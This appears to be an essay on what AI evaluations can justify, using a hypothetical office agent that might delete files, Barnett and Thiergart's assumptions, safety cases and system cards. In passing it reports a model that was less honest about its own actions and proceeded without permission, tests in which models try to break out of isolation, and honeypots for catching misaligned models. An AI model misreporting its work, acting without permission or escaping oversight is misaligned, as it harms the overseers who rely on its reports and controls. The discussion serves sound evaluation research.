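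One test measured whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write data outside the memory reserved for it. The model initially exploited only 5 per cent of them. When another team built better software around the same model, it exploited 71 per cent in one attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. It would still be true to report that the model "exploited 5 per cent of the flaws in this test", but a report that it "cannot exploit most such flaws" would have been false even before the second team's work.

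One observed run would prove that the office agent can delete a file without permission. The claim that it cannot do so covers every instruction and set of tools that anyone might give it, and the claim that it will not covers every situation it will meet in use. Nobody can observe all of those cases. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about honeypots, which are tests that give a model an apparent chance to do harm undetected. A honeypot can expose a misaligned model, but a clean result isn't strong evidence that a model is aligned.

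Saying that a model "can" do something also claims less than it seems to. One good translation may be enough to show that a model can translate a contract, but whether it can be relied on to translate contracts is a separate claim, about untested cases. One success is not always enough even for the narrower claim, since a model that answers a single four-option question correctly may have guessed.

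Barnett and Thiergart's statement that evaluations can't set upper bounds applies to capabilities. Random sampling can still set an upper bound on how *often* a system does something in specified conditions, as the 1,000 runs do for deletions. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, where evaluators only need to find everything that attackers could get the model to do. This requires evaluators to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities, for example because they can train it further and attackers can't. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short of this standard.

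This argument is about tests that observe behaviour, so it doesn't rule out other evidence that an agent cannot do something. If it has no password for a database and engineers have checked that it can't obtain one, they may have good grounds for claiming that it can't delete records there.

### What silence does

An evaluator who suspends judgement on (c) takes no side on whether it is true, but the effect of doing so depends on what the firm will do by default. If the firm plans to connect the agent on Monday unless someone objects, it will go ahead, but if its policy requires a signed statement that (c) is true, it will not.

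In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim describes both trusting evaluations and ignoring them as failures. He accepts that scores are hard to interpret, that developers train towards well-known tests, and that results can vary from run to run. But he repeats the saying that the first data point is the most valuable. Policymakers will make decisions anyway, and without evaluations they often make them with no evidence.

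A simple calculation illustrates the saying. If an evaluator treats every failure rate as equally likely, the probability of a failure in the first trial is one half. One clean trial reduces the probability of a failure in the next trial to one third, while going from 1,000 clean trials to 1,001 reduces it by only about 0.0001 percentage points. The office agent has had 1,000 trials in copied folders and none on anything like a live database. The firm would therefore learn more from a few trials on a restored copy of the database than from another 1,000 folder tasks.

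Manheim gives a good reason to run and report imperfect tests, but not to believe more than they support. He wants reports to state what the evaluators did, what the results imply and what someone should do differently because of them, since information that changes nobody's actions has no value in the formal sense. A moderate agnostic can provide much of this. For example, "We have not tested live databases, and these results are no reason to connect the agent to them" is useful to a firm that was about to treat the clean record as permission to connect it, even though the statement makes no prediction about the agent.

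People who agree that the evidence is poor can still disagree about what to do in the meantime. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, argues that premature safety standards could be badly designed and hold back progress, but that moving too slowly could mean tolerating serious risks. Because research mature enough to resolve this could take decades, he wants companies to adopt rough commitments early and revise them often. These commitments will frequently lack good justification, and he suggests that critics look at how often companies revise them and whether companies resolve the open questions they list.

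A company can follow Karnofsky's advice and keep to a provisional limit without asserting that the limit is safe. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking the user for permission. OpenAI could hold the model back without showing how often customers would encounter this behaviour.

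### Declaring the assumptions

Evaluators who do assert a claim about untested conditions can show readers what the claim depends on. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Independent experts would review the justifications. The paper lists three assumptions that evaluators make when they conclude that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability. The table adapts them to claim (c).

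| Assumption | What it requires for claim (c) | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators have considered every way the system could cause harm | They know every way the agent could remove a live record | A review of its tools, passwords and permissions |
| The test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous ones | An agent that would misuse a live database would also misbehave in copied folders | Records of agents that worked in both settings |
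| The evaluators got the system to show its full abilities | The agent couldn't do more damage than it did in testing | Attempts to make it delete records, with extra training and better tools |

The second assumption is the weakest, because the agent had no chance to use database permissions in the copied folders. Stating the assumption explicitly makes this weakness obvious to readers, who might never think of it if they were told only that the agent "passed 1,000 tests".

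For future models, Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions. Developers often look for precursors, which are milder abilities that they expect to see before a dangerous one. This works only if:

- evaluators have considered the threats that the next models could pose;
- the test tasks really measure the precursors;
- a model can't acquire the dangerous ability without them;
- evaluators can get models to show them;
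- they appear early enough for someone to react;
- developers track everything that makes models more capable; and
- forecasts based on all this are accurate.

If each of the seven assumptions had an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only about 70 per cent. Someone could therefore find each one reasonable and still have poor grounds for the conclusion. Claim (d) has a similar problem whenever a firm argues that it would have seen warning signs in the current version.

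Barnett and Thiergart say that without justified assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. This is close to moderate agnosticism, but stricter if new tasks of the same kind also count as beyond the tests. They go further and propose stopping development of high-risk systems unless reviewers judge that the assumptions very probably hold. This proposal sets a default, so evaluating it requires weighing the consequences of stopping or continuing as well as assessing the evidence. It is most persuasive where a mistake could be catastrophic, because F in the cost formula is then so large that even a small q is too high.

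### Building a safety case

A safety case organises such assumptions, and the evidence for them, into an argument for one conclusion. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) word that conclusion as "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". "Acceptably" makes the conclusion depend on the consequences of error, and "in a given context" limits it to stated conditions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. It recommends that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

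A safety case for (c) based on the approval program would need three supporting claims: that every deletion passes through the program, that the program rejects unsigned requests, and that the agent can't change the program or forge a signature. A critic could then challenge a specific claim. For example, evidence that the agent could use an administrator's password would defeat the first.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI similarly says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

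*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu (卜) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's review process. After the team responsible for a training run writes its safety case, a member of another team looks for gaps in it and writes a dissent with an independent assessment of the risk. The first team has to respond. Senior leaders for research and safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing all affected training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

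The dissent is a good way to find rival explanations of a clean record, because its writer's job is to look for them. The plan for pausing requires the company to act if it loses its grounds for the claim. But the author, the dissenter and the people with a veto all work for OpenAI, so the process is less independent than the expert review that Barnett and Thiergart want. The guidelines do require that internal oversight bodies can see the safety case and that auditors have enough access to check it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A case that met them would therefore support no conclusion about how an agent behaves once it is deployed.

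Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but doubts that following it fully would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about its reliance on listing risks, a weakness it shares with the first of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if something blocked it or the model gave up. Counting such attempts would improve the evidence, since blocked attempts may be far more common than successful ones and can show a tendency before it does any damage.

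OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to external use. During training, when OpenAI is less certain that a model is aligned, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. Isolation makes the safety argument depend less on what the model is inclined to do. To test whether the isolation holds, OpenAI regularly has its strongest models try to break out.

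### What system cards assert

Outsiders rely on many claims in system cards, and the support for those claims varies within a single card. Anthropic's statement about Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness, for example, described what happened in tests and made no prediction about use. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, contains claims that go beyond what happened in tests.

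One of that card's biology tests gave 32 participants up to 16 hours with the model to work on a problem about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic wrote that the results "suggest" the model is very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging what is new.

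That wording fits the test. The claim is about what the model can do in the kind of work the evaluators observed, and "suggest" is appropriate because much of the evidence is opinion about what people would have managed without the model. Anthropic also decided that the model had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. This is a claim about what the model can't do, and low scores after 16 hours are weaker evidence about what teams with more time could do. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher score would have changed it. If nobody specified that score in advance, readers can't tell whether the test could have refuted the claim.

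Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up the company's own AI research. Days earlier METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up this research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model of fairly similar ability, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's conclusion. But it is uncertain enough that Mowshowitz has good reason to object to a confident statement about this model.

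Readers could judge such claims more easily if evaluators stated the method behind each one and that method's known weaknesses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) partly does this by describing what fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits can each reveal and where each falls short.

### The four claims rewritten

The firm first wrote all four of its claims about the office agent as statements of what it "will not" do. The table shows how each view would permit them to be worded, assuming that the moderate agnostic's criterion excludes changes of language, session length, storage, permissions and version. We also assume engineers have established that the agent can delete files and records only through a program that requires a signed approval.

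| Claim | Strong agnosticism | Moderate agnosticism | Mechanism view |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Further tasks of the same kind | "If the tasks keep coming from this rule and the agent stays the same, a deletion rate above 0.3% is hard to reconcile with 1,000 clean runs." | "For this version, on tasks from this rule, the deletion rate is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence." | The moderate's claim, and: "The agent will not delete files without a signed approval." |
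| (b) Long sessions in another language | "Nobody has observed this." | "Unresolved. We would need to test long sessions in that language." | "The agent will not delete files without a signed approval, whatever the language or length of the session." |
| (c) Live databases, wider permissions | "Nobody has observed this." | "Unresolved. We would need to test the wider permissions on a realistic copy." | "The agent will not delete records without a signed approval, provided that the wider permissions give it no other way to do so." |
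| (d) The next version | "Nobody has observed this." | "Unresolved. We would need to test the new version." | "The next version will not delete files without a signed approval, provided that its tools and permissions stay the same and it can't defeat the program." |

If the agent's learned caution were the only safeguard, evaluators who accept the mechanism view could justify no more than moderate agnosticism about any of the four claims, because nobody has an established account of that caution. With the approval program in place, the claims in the last column all depend on the agent having no other way to delete anything, so one overlooked password could make them all false. If a mistake on the live databases would cost $500,000 and waiting would cost $10,000, the evaluators should be about 98 per cent sure that they have found every way to bypass the program before they assert (c).
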